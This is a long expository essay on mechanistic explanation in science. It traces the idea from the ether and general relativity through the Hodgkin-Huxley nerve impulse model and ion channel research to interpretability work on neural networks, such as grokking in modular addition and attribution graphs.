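The medium, called the ether, also had problems. It had to be stiff to transmit light's sideways vibrations, yet the planets moved through it without slowing down. George Stokes suggested that it might behave like pitch, which shatters under a quick blow but flows under a slow push. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether by comparing light beams sent in two directions. The effect they saw was less than a twentieth of what they expected.

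Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether in his theory by supposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move through it. In 1905 Albert Einstein obtained the same results without the ether, which he called superfluous, by assuming that the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for everyone in steady motion. No experiment had refuted Lorentz's version, since it made the same predictions, but physicists dropped the ether because nobody could find any effect it had.

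They kept the field. At each point in space it has an electric strength E and a magnetic strength B. For a simple wave travelling along a line, with x for position and t for time, Maxwell's equations reduce to

∂B/∂t = −∂E/∂x and ∂E/∂t = −c²∂B/∂x.

The left side of each equation is how fast one field strength changes at a point, and the right side is how steeply the other varies in space there. So what happens at a point depends only on what is right beside it, and a disturbance travels at speed c. Influence passes between adjacent points, as local causality requires, but no matter carries it.

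Maxwell argued that the field is more than a way of calculating. A radio signal from Mars takes several minutes to reach the earth, and during those minutes its energy has left the transmitter but not reached the receiver. If energy always exists somewhere, the signal's energy must be in the space between them. Maxwell concluded that this space contains a medium. Later physicists concluded only that the field itself carries the energy.

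### Gravity becomes local again

Physicists can write Newton's gravity as a field too, but its equation doesn't contain time, so if something moved the sun, the field would change everywhere at once. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter and energy bend spacetime, and bodies in free fall follow the straightest paths through it. Changes in the bending spread at the speed of light, so the earth would respond about eight minutes after the sun moved.

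Evidence favors general relativity where it disagrees with Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's law predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away. Gamma rays from the same collision arrived less than two seconds after the waves, so the waves had travelled at almost exactly the speed of light, as general relativity predicts. General relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's theory for weak gravity and slow bodies, which explains why Newton's theory worked so well without a mechanism.

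SelfAwarePatterns' *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) concludes that the mechanical philosophy "was vindicated", at least until quantum mechanics challenged it again. This is half right. Huygens and Leibniz, and Newton in his letter to Bentley, were right that something had to happen between the sun and the earth. But they expected matter to push on matter, and spacetime isn't a fluid that pushes. Physics kept the requirement that action be local but dropped the requirement of contact. Local action is also less secure than it looked in 1915, because measurements on widely separated quantum particles show correlations that no ordinary local cause can explain.

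### Four kinds of basic activity

Gravity and electromagnetism are part of a longer history. Machamer and colleagues describe how scientists kept adding new entities and activities to their explanations. Galileo's explanations drew on simple machines such as the lever and the balance. Chemists and researchers studying electricity added attractions, repulsions and bonds in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and physicists added energy. Machamer and colleagues expect scientists to add more.

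Today's molecular biologists end their explanations in activities that come from different parts of this history:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Would Descartes have allowed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometrico-mechanical | Fitting, turning, colliding, bending | Yes |
| Electro-chemical | Attracting, repelling, bonding, breaking | No, unless contact explained it |
| Energetic | Diffusion across a membrane | Probably, as molecules moving and colliding |
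| Electro-magnetic | Conduction of nerve impulses, navigation by some sea animals | No, unless contact explained it |

Most mechanisms combine physical contact with chemical forces. An enzyme holds the molecule it works on partly by shape and partly by chemical attraction. Aspirin's acetyl group first bonds to the COX enzyme and then blocks arachidonic acid. Descartes would have accepted the obstruction, but he would have had to explain the bond with something like his screw-shaped particles.

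The history also explains the order in which biologists tried ideas about protein synthesis. Watson suggested that amino acids drop into holes of the right shape, which is a seventeenth-century kind of mechanism. Crick's solution used hydrogen bonding, which biologists could propose as an explanation only after chemists such as Linus Pauling had studied weak bonds.

### Is mechanism a matter of fashion?

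Machamer and colleagues say that no logical argument gives these four kinds of activity their special position. What people find intelligible depends on the period and the field. They also suggest that our sense of what is intelligible comes from human experience: we see things collide, feel ourselves push and pull, and perhaps understand attraction and repulsion partly through our emotions.

Habit and loyalty had some influence on which theories scientists accepted. British scientists adopted Newton's theory decades before those on the Continent did, though both could read the same book. The quarrel over whether Newton or Leibniz had invented the calculus hardened opinion on both sides.

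But fashion affected the timing more than the outcome, since the Continental mathematicians who had most reason to resist supplied much of the best evidence. A fashionable idea can also fail when tested. In the 1780s many Parisians believed that Franz Mesmer and his followers could cure people with an invisible fluid called animal magnetism. A royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier had one of Mesmer's followers magnetise a tree in Franklin's garden, then led a blindfolded boy to several other trees, and he fainted at one that nobody had magnetised. The theory of gravitational attraction passed tests that it could have failed, and did so for more than two centuries before physicists found its limits.

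### Lower standards or better ones?

Chomsky gives a more pessimistic account. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), he takes up David Hume's judgment that Newton, while seeming to unveil some of nature's mysteries, also showed the imperfections of the mechanical philosophy. Chomsky thinks scientists responded by lowering their aim from understanding the world to finding theories they could understand. In another book, quoted by Mere Orthodoxy, he summarizes his view as "when mechanism fails, understanding fails".

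John Locke's change of mind fits this account. In 1690 he wrote that bodies act "by impulse and nothing else", meaning by contact. After studying Newton, he accepted on the evidence that bodies could act without contact and promised to correct the passage, but he added that he still could not conceive how they did so.

Philosophers argued for much of the eighteenth century about how to interpret a force without a mechanism, but some soon treated gravity as a plain fact about matter. By 1713 Cotes was arguing that gravity belongs among the basic qualities of matter, along with size and solidity, and George Berkeley included it in a list of such qualities as if this were the common view. Chomsky could say that people like Cotes had become used to gravity without understanding it.

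His argument gives contact a special status it never deserved. When one billiard ball hits another, the atoms don't touch as Descartes imagined. They are kept apart by electric forces and a quantum rule that stops electrons from occupying the same state. Maxwell and Kelvin had hoped to explain fields mechanically, but physicists now use fields to explain why objects push each other. Collisions seemed understandable to the mechanical philosophers because they had seen and felt so many of them. Giving up a standard based on that familiarity looks more like correcting a mistake than settling for a lesser explanation.

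Chomsky is right that something was lost. A Cartesian could hope to picture all of physics as a very complicated clock, and nobody can picture curved spacetime that way. But a physicist can work out what curved spacetime will do to a light ray that passes the sun, and why, and so understands it much better than Descartes understood a planet.

### Does "mechanism" still rule anything out?

John Dupré, James Woodward and others have complained that if scientists may add any activity that the evidence supports, the word "mechanism" might end up covering everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a mechanism no longer has to work by pushing and pulling, be a machine, run in a straight sequence, be located in one place or give the same result every time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science finds only one core idea left, that we explain things by their causes and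 by the organised capacities of their parts.

That core still excludes a lot. The Stanford list of things that are not mechanisms includes correlations, mere sequences, static arrangements, fundamental laws, inactive objects, arguments and proofs, truths of logic and mathematics, symmetries, and classifications. The periodic table, for example, summarizes what many chemical mechanisms have in common but is not itself a mechanism.

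The entry on fundamental laws implies that if gravity had turned out to be fundamental, it would have had no mechanism, and Leibniz would have been asking Newton for something that doesn't exist. Gravity could still have been a step in the mechanism of the tides. So an explanation can be acceptable even if it uses an activity with no known mechanism.

The critics have a point about what the list leaves in. Scientists could use Descartes's concept to reject some hypotheses in advance, but they can't use today's concept that way. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a small but complete larva. He decided that no machine could do this and attributed it to a guiding agency he called entelechy. He meant it as an alternative to mechanism, but someone could describe it as another entity with its own activity, which would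 satisfy the minimal definition. Entelechy failed instead because Driesch could not say how strong it was, where it acted or what it would do in the next experiment, whereas biologists who looked for signals between the cells found some they could block.

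## The nerve impulse: one mechanism explained in stages since 1952

Physiologists explained the nerve impulse using charges, ions and, later, the shapes of proteins. They didn't have to add a new kind of basic activity to science, whereas physicists did to explain gravity. But each explanation since 1952 has contained a step that later researchers had to explain, as Suppes would have expected.

### Holding the voltage still

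The inside of a resting nerve fibre is electrically negative compared with the fluid around it. An impulse, or action potential, is a brief reversal of this voltage that travels along the fibre. In the late 1930s the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley pushed an electrode down the inside of a squid's giant nerve fibre, which is about half a millimetre thick. Huxley (2002) recalled that the inside was at about −45 millivolts at rest and about +40 at the peak of an impulse. They published the result without an explanation.

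The nerve impulse was hard to explain because its causes run in a loop. Ions, which are electrically charged atoms, cross the membrane and change the voltage, and the voltage changes how easily ions cross. After the war, Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with the voltage clamp. The experimenter chooses a voltage, and an amplifier supplies whatever current will keep the membrane there. That current matches the one the ions carry, so measuring it shows how much current the ions carry at that voltage. Because the experimenter sets the voltage, clamping it is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

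To tell the ions apart, Hodgkin and Huxley replaced the sodium in the seawater around the nerve fibre with choline, a larger ion that hardly crosses the membrane. They worked out the sodium current by comparing recordings made with and without sodium. When they raised the voltage inside the fibre, the membrane quickly let sodium through and then stopped, even though the voltage stayed up. Potassium started to flow later and kept flowing.

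### The equation

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, combined these results in one equation. In modern notation it is

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − EK) + gNa m³h (V − ENa) + gL (V − EL).

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| I | The total current through a patch of membrane |
| C dV/dt | The current that charges the membrane, where V is the voltage across it and C is its capacity to store charge |
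| gK n⁴ (V − EK) | The potassium current |
| gNa m³h (V − ENa) | The sodium current |
| gL (V − EL) | A small leak of chloride and other ions |

The last three terms follow Ohm's law, by which current is voltage times conductance, or how easily current flows. The maximum conductances for potassium and sodium are gK and gNa, and gL is the constant conductance of the leak. Each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops, because the ions' tendency to spread out balances the electrical force on them. EK is a little below the resting voltage and ENa is far above it, so during an impulse potassium flows out and sodium flows in.

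The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and they set how much of the maximum conductance is available at each moment. For n, the rule is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. The rules for m and h have the same form with different rates. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly, n rises more slowly, and h falls.

The fourth power is there because potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. Suppose n rises from 0 as 1 − e^(−t), with t in milliseconds, and later falls from 1 as e^(−t):

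| Milliseconds after the change | n while rising | n⁴ while rising | n⁴ while falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.00001 |

When n rises 60 percent, from 0.5 to 0.8, n⁴ grows more than sixfold. At a fixed voltage, the current therefore starts slowly and then rises steeply.

In one fibre, the potassium conductance settled at 1.47 units when Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage by 10 millivolts and at 10.29 units when they raised it by 38. Their model made the conductance proportional to the fourth power of a variable, n. They calculated n as 0.50 and 0.81 in these two cases by taking fourth roots, so the final conductances could not test whether the fourth power was right. The delay before the conductance rose could test it, and the measured delay was somewhat longer than the calculated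 one. They wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but that the improvement was not worth the extra complication.

In the equation, an impulse begins when a stimulus raises the voltage a little, so m rises and sodium enters. The sodium raises the voltage further, which raises m again. Then h falls and n rises, so sodium stops entering while potassium leaves, and the voltage drops. For a while afterwards, n is still high and h still low, so a second stimulus has little or no effect.

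Hodgkin and Huxley took the constants from clamped membranes, which cannot produce an impulse because their voltage is held fixed, and then calculated what a free membrane would do. To find how fast an impulse travels, they guessed a speed and worked out the voltage step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards infinity, and they tried another. The speed that worked for one fibre was 18.8 metres per second, and they had measured 21.2. Their calculations also matched the impulse's shape and the recovery time after it, but overestimated how much potassium crosses the membrane in each impulse. They had no satisfactory explanation for this error.

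### What had a known basis in 1952

The ions, voltages and conductances in the equation were real causes, and experimenters could change several of them directly. For example, lowering the sodium outside the fibre far enough reversed the sodium current. But n, m and h had no known physical basis. Hodgkin and Huxley chose formulas for them that fitted the measured curves and were simple enough to calculate with.

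They did suggest what the formulas might mean. Potassium might cross only where four charged particles have all moved to the right position in the membrane. If the particles move independently and each is in position with probability n, the chance that all four are in position is n⁴. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that this fits the quick fall because all four particles have to move to let potassium through, but only one has to move back to stop it. Sodium would need three particles in position and no fourth particle blocking the way, which gives m³h.

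Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take this mechanism as established. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", and that very different equations would probably have worked as well. In an earlier proposal, from 1949, they had suggested that negatively charged carrier molecules move sodium across the membrane. This agreed reasonably well with some early measurements, but it implied that a large outward current should come before the inward one, and their later experiments showed no sign of it.

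They were more confident that whatever moves in the membrane must behave as if it had about six charges, though they could not say what it was. Sodium conductance can grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 millivolts. The odds of a singly charged particle's position change by the same factor for every 25 millivolts, so the steeper change requires about 25/4, or six, charges.

### Channels

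*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels. In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue that ions pass through water-filled pores in proteins, and that these pores have gates. Many colleagues thought this premature. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver quotes Hille's recollection of meetings between 1965 and 1973 at which prominent scientists asked anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the word implied nothing about mechanism, which made it only a filler word.

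In 1973 Armstrong and two colleagues put a protein-cutting enzyme inside squid fibres. The sodium conductance still switched on, but it no longer switched itself off. This supported the separate roles of m and h, though Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, notes that it also exposed a mistake in the equation for h, which wrongly implies that the part that shuts off the current responds to voltage by itself.

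Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded currents through single channels in 1976 by pressing a fine glass pipette against a muscle cell. These currents are a few trillionths of an ampere and start and stop at random. *Statistical field theory of the transmission of nerve impulses* gives an example in which one open channel passes 41 million ions a second, far more than a carrier could transport. The channels recorded in 1976 open in response to a chemical messenger, so they were not the channels the equation describes. Fred Sigworth and Neher recorded single sodium channels in 1980. When they added up several hundred of the jagged traces, they got a smooth curve like the current in a whole cell.

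The smoothness comes from the large number of channels. If N channels open independently, each with probability p, the number open at any moment averages Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). With p = 0.4, a patch of 100 channels has 40 open, give or take 5. A million channels have 400,000 open, give or take 490, a variation of about 0.1%.

In 1984 a group led by Shosaku Numa published the sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel, and in 1987 several groups identified a potassium channel gene in a strain of fruit fly that shakes its legs. A sodium channel is one long protein with four similar sections, while this kind of potassium channel consists of four separate proteins. Each section or protein has a helix, called S4, with a positive charge at nearly every third position, and these are the moving charges that Hodgkin and Huxley had inferred.

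Hodgkin and Huxley kept the fourth power in n⁴ partly for convenience, although it now looks like a discovery because the potassium channel has four S4 helices. The sodium channel matches their equations less closely. According to *Electrostatic tuning of NaV channel activation* (2026), three of its four sections open the channel quickly and the fourth links opening to shutting off. This resembles m³h, except that the fourth section is another voltage sensor rather than a particle that blocks the pore.

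In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group published the structure of a potassium channel from a bacterium. It explained how a channel can let potassium through but keep out sodium, which is smaller. Ions in water have water molecules around them. The narrowest part of the pore has oxygen atoms at the right distance to replace the water around a potassium ion. A sodium ion is too small to fit snugly between them, so it gives up its water less easily. But this channel has no voltage sensor, so its structure could not show how voltage opens and closes the gate.

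### The voltage sensor

In 2003, MacKinnon's group published the structure of a voltage-controlled channel and proposed that S4 and part of its neighbor swing through the fatty membrane like a paddle, carrying the charges 15 to 20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). This started a dispute. Other researchers thought S4 slides and turns inside the protein, and some measured movements of only a few ångströms.

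The dispute was hard to settle because purifying a channel removes the voltage across it. As *Voltage-sensing domains* describes, most structures therefore show the sensors in the "up" position, which they take when the voltage inside the cell has risen. Researchers could not see where the sensors sit before the voltage rises.

Mandala and MacKinnon (2025), in *Electric field–induced pore constriction in the human Kv2.1 channel*, got around this problem. They put a human potassium channel into tiny fatty bubbles and let potassium leak out, which made the inside up to 145 millivolts more negative than the outside. They then froze the bubbles and examined them with an electron microscope. In some channels, all four S4 helices had slid down by about 5 ångströms, one turn of the helix, and the pore had narrowed from about 13 ångströms to 9.5. The helices seem to push directly on the walls of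 the pore. The resolution was too low to tell whether the pore was fully closed or still closing.

In other channels, two of the four sensors were down and the pore was still open. This fits poorly with Hodgkin and Huxley's suggestion that one particle out of place is enough to stop the current. It doesn't refute n⁴ as a description of the squid's potassium current, because this is a different channel and a frozen structure shows the pore's width, not the current through it.

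Two other studies of closed channels used Shaker, the fruit-fly channel. Agrawal, Mendoza Uriarte and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding electromechanical coupling in shaker potassium ion channel*, studied a mutant in which most of the sensor's movement happens without opening the pore. They found a closed gate, a tilted S4 and a sensor about 5 ångströms lower than usual. Pinto-Anwandter (2025), in *Voltage gating and 4-aminopyridine inhibition in the Shaker Kv channel*, built a computer model of the closed channel and identified a hydrogen bond that has to break before the channel can open.

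The sensor does not move the same way in every channel. *Infrared photons generated by voltage-gated sodium channel dynamics* gives a movement of 10 to 12 ångströms for S4 in sodium channels. In *Structural basis of voltage-dependent gating in BK channels*, Contreras, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that S4 tilts and its charged side chains swing in BK channels, which respond to calcium as well as voltage. Some of the old disagreement may therefore have come from treating different channels as if they were the same. BK channels also don't seem to close by narrowing. In *Lipid gating of BK channels and activation mechanism by negatively charged lipids*, Mironenko, de Groot and Kopec (2026) report that the pore looks wide open in structures where it should be shut, and that it is still unclear what stops the ions.

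### The model example of 2000

Machamer and colleagues used the sodium channel in 2000 to show what a description of a mechanism without gaps looks like. Most of it has survived:

| Step in the 2000 account | How it stands now |
|---|---|
| The rising voltage repels positive charges in a helix | Correct: this is S4, which moves outward |
| The helix rotates and opens the pore | Partly correct: S4 also slides, and the gate is at the inner ends of other helices |
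| Hairpin-shaped loops move into the pore from outside | Wrong: the loops are already part of the pore |
| Sodium ions pass through into the cell | Correct |

*Voltage-Gated Sodium Channel Dysfunction in Epilepsy* (2025) describes both the loops and the gate. The bacterial potassium channel of 1998 had already supported this account, since its loops were in place while its gate was shut. The example that Machamer and colleagues gave had no gap at this step, but the step turned out to be wrong, as with Watson's holes. They based the example on a 1992 textbook and called it idealized, so the error doesn't damage their definition of a mechanism.

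Their example left out how the channel shuts itself off, and researchers have revised that step too. Textbooks long described a "ball" on a "chain" that plugs the pore from inside, much like the blocking particle of 1952. *Molecular Basis of Sodium Channel Inactivation* (Bezanilla, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent evidence doesn't fit this description. In this account, the fourth voltage sensor moves, a short piece of the protein slips into a pocket beside the pore, and the helices around the pore then shift, all in less than two milliseconds.

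### Did the 1952 model explain the impulse?

Craver argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations alone do not explain the nerve impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear but did not explain why they moved. The formulas for n, m and h make the model "phenomenal" at the point that matters to him, because they summarize how conductance changes without giving the cause. An equation also can't show which of its variables are causes, since anyone can rearrange it. Craver accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley knew a good deal about ions and membranes, which gave them a mechanism sketch. In his view, the discovery of ion channels turned that sketch into an explanation.

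The model also tests the covering-law view, since it contains physical laws and the impulse can be calculated from it. *Physical Law and Mechanistic Explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley Model* (2008) calls it an apparent "dream case" for that view but argues that the derivation doesn't explain the impulse.

The philosopher Arnon Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, replies that the model left out molecular structure on purpose. The model explains little about why a single gate opens, but it does explain how many gates together produce an impulse. This requires only that each gate is either open or shut, that voltage sets the odds of its being open, and that the gates act independently. Sigworth and Neher confirmed this in 1980 without knowing what a channel looked like.

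Levy is right that one can calculate an impulse without knowing the structure of a channel. But he gives the 1952 work too much credit for showing that the membrane has separate gates. The same equation would hold if every part of the membrane changed its conductance smoothly. Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for separate gates, such as the failure of the carrier idea and the finding that warming the fibre made sodium conductance rise much faster but hardly changed its maximum. The single-channel recordings were far stronger evidence.

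Craver is right about n, m and h, and Hodgkin and Huxley made the same point before him. His comparison with Ptolemy works less well for the rest of the equation. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, blocks the flow of sodium and stops the impulse, whereas astronomers could not remove one of Ptolemy's circles to test its effect on a planet. Craver also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's observation that the conductances could have come from a lookup table. That supports Craver's claim that the formulas don't explain the conductances. But if a table would have given the same impulse, then the conductances can explain the impulse whatever the formulas mean. Hodgkin and Huxley made the same distinction. Just after their warning, they wrote that the changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had calculated.

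Pence adds that a mere summary of data could not have been wrong about h in the way the enzyme experiment revealed, because it would have implied nothing about the effect of cutting away part of the channel. He suggests that the two sides mean different things by "action potential". Hodgkin and Huxley explained it if the term means the voltage spike that physiologists had known about since the nineteenth century, but they had only a sketch if it includes what the molecules do. Mandala and MacKinnon still call the link between the sensor and the pore the biggest open question in the field.

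## Neural networks: every part visible, the workings still unexplained

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can see every part from the start, unlike physiologists, who spent decades trying to see the parts that open and close a nerve cell's membrane. But the researchers still can't explain how most of these networks work.

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is its activation, which goes on to the next layer. If a neuron receives 2 and 3 and its weights are 0.5 and 1, its activation is 4. If the second weight were −1, the total would be −2 and the activation 0.

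A training program, not a person, sets the weights. They start at random values, and the program adjusts them slightly, many times over, to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with each input. A language model is a large network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

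### No gap in the arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An engineer at Anthropic could print out every multiplication and addition behind that answer. Each line would follow from earlier lines by arithmetic, so the chain would have no gap by Elster's definition. The engineer could also change any number and run the model again. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, and they see complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory.

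The printout would be long. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights and uses nearly all of them for each token. Someone who checked one multiplication a second would need more than 200 years to get through a single token.

A patient reader of the printout still wouldn't learn why the model answered "Austin". Perhaps the model got there in two steps, by way of Texas. Or perhaps "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together in its training text, and it went straight from one to the other. Both routes consist of multiplications and additions, and no line in the printout is labeled "Texas". An atom-by-atom description of a nerve cell has the same drawback. Researchers lack a set of parts that would let them make sense of the chain of calculations.

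### From neurons to features

Single neurons were the obvious candidates for explaining how a network works. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes image classifiers with neurons that respond to curves. But many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that such a neuron is active doesn't tell a researcher which of those things the network has detected.

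A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A made-up network with two neurons and three concepts shows how it could work:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each concept is a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To check for dogs, a later layer can multiply the two activations by 1 and 0 and add the results. The total is 1 if the text is about dogs and −0.5 if it is about music or rain, so replacing negative totals with zero gives the right answer in each case. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts. The arrangement fails if all three come up at once, because their activations add up to zero. It works only when few concepts are present at a time,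 as in most text.

Sparse dictionary methods try to undo this mixing. Researchers train a second network to reproduce the activations of the first. The second network uses a much larger set of units, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero. Each unit then stands for one direction in the original activations, which researchers call a feature. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that together carry out a task.

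Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that people use "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The difference matters because researchers can find a real pattern and still be wrong about what it represents.

### Testing a link by patching

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an internal state affects the network's answer. They run the network on one input and record part of its internal state. Then they run it on another input, replace the same part with the recorded one, and see what the network outputs.

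In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of Llama's internal state that represents the starting month in questions such as "two months after April." They had a program search the 4,096 numbers that Llama uses to represent each token. They then recorded the state for "six months after October" and copied only the part that seemed to represent the starting month into the state for "two months after April." If they had found the right part, Llama's answer should change from June to December, which is two months after October. Copying just eight directions in the space of those 4,096 numbers was enough to produce the predicted answer more than 95 percent of the time.

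Patching gives a network a new input while setting the mediator to the value it had under the old one. Mediation analysis needs this combination, which nobody can observe in a person.

### Addition on a clock face

The first network whose workings researchers described nearly completely had a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

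On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30 degrees. So 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150, which add up to 420. That is one full turn and 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, which give a point's position on the circle. It can then add two angles x and y with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

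For 270 and 150 degrees, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network also has to score every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues found that the score depends on cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of the answer. This is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. On a single dial the margin is small, since 1 and 3 o'clock both score 0.87. The network gets a clearer result by using several circles that turn at different rates. Suppose a second dial counts 150 degrees for each hour instead of 30:

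| Answer | Score at 30° an hour | Score at 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No other answer has a total above 0. The best wrong answer now scores half as much as the right one, down from 87 percent.

The real network had 113 "hours" and used five circles. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would each score about −2.

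As evidence for this, Nanda and colleagues showed that a sum of five waves accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. The network did no better than chance when they removed those five frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. When they replaced the network's scores with the ones their formula gave, the error on pairs the network hadn't trained on fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Their description predicts the results of such changes, so it is much more than a summary of inputs and outputs.

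The analysis also explained a sudden improvement during training. The network was trained on 30 percent of the possible pairs, and it soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly learned to answer nearly all the others, a change researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that they had been growing steadily before this happened. The jump came when the training program, which constantly shrinks weights that contribute little to correct answers, removed what the network had memorised.

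### What later studies changed

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks add in another way. They called this method the "pizza" and the earlier one, which Nanda's group had found, the "clock". A pizza network adds the positions of the two points, which gives an arrow pointing halfway between them. For 9 and 5 the arrow points at 7, or 210 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 420. The arrow shortens as the numbers get further apart on the dial, and it vanishes for opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3. The strength of a pizza network's answer should therefore depend on the distance between the two numbers, while a clock network's should not.

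This was discouraging, because if small networks that do the same task work in unrelated ways, researchers can't expect an explanation of one to apply to another. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the networks that Zhong's group had published and found the same arrangement in both kinds. Even in the "clock" network, the first layer of neurons received the sum of the two points, and these neurons were most active when the numbers were close together. They concluded that the clock, as Zhong's group described it, doesn't arise in practice.

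*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It uses a measure from Zhong's group that is high when the right answer's score doesn't depend on the distance between the numbers. Zhong's group reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The newer networks all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Both findings could be right, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to the first neurons, while the measure is based on the output scores. Later steps could even out the effect of distance.

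As with the sodium channel, most of the original account has survived, and the dispute is about a step in the middle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes, in less detail, what clock and pizza networks have in common. In a network with 59 numbers, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers about four above and below it, since 59/15 is 3.93. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one.

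He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how individual neurons contribute in a simpler network of 512 neurons. Each neuron uses a single frequency and gives a noisy answer. Neurons that share a frequency start from evenly spread angles, so their errors cancel, much as errors do in a large vote. The paper also gives an etiological explanation of how the network came to be this way. Each neuron starts with a random mix of frequencies, and the one that is strongest and best aligned grows fastest until it has displaced the rest.

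Modular multiplication is a good example of how much depends on finding the right parts. Networks learn it too, but when researchers looked for frequencies as they had for addition, they found nearly all of them at once and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had listed the numbers in the wrong order. With seven numbers, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7:

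| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 4 is 3^4 and 5 is 3^5, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3^9. Powers of 3 repeat every six, so 3^9 equals 3^3, which is 6. This matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the network turns out to use a few clear frequencies, and it multiplies by adding angles on a circle. Reordering the numbers didn't change the network, and researchers could already read all of its weights.

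### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can list every possible input for modular addition, but not for a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method that explains one answer at a time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are mostly features and whose arrows show how strongly each node affects the next.

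A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's. Between them are layers of neurons, which work on each token separately. To make a graph, the researchers first train a replacement for those neurons. It receives the same inputs as the neurons and has to produce the same outputs, but with features, and the training minimises

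reconstruction error + λ × activity of the features,

where λ sets how heavily activity counts. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

The replacement only approximates the original. In a smaller research model, the best version gave the same most likely next token as the original in half the cases the group tested. So for the prompt they want to explain, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other token, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output, but only for that prompt.

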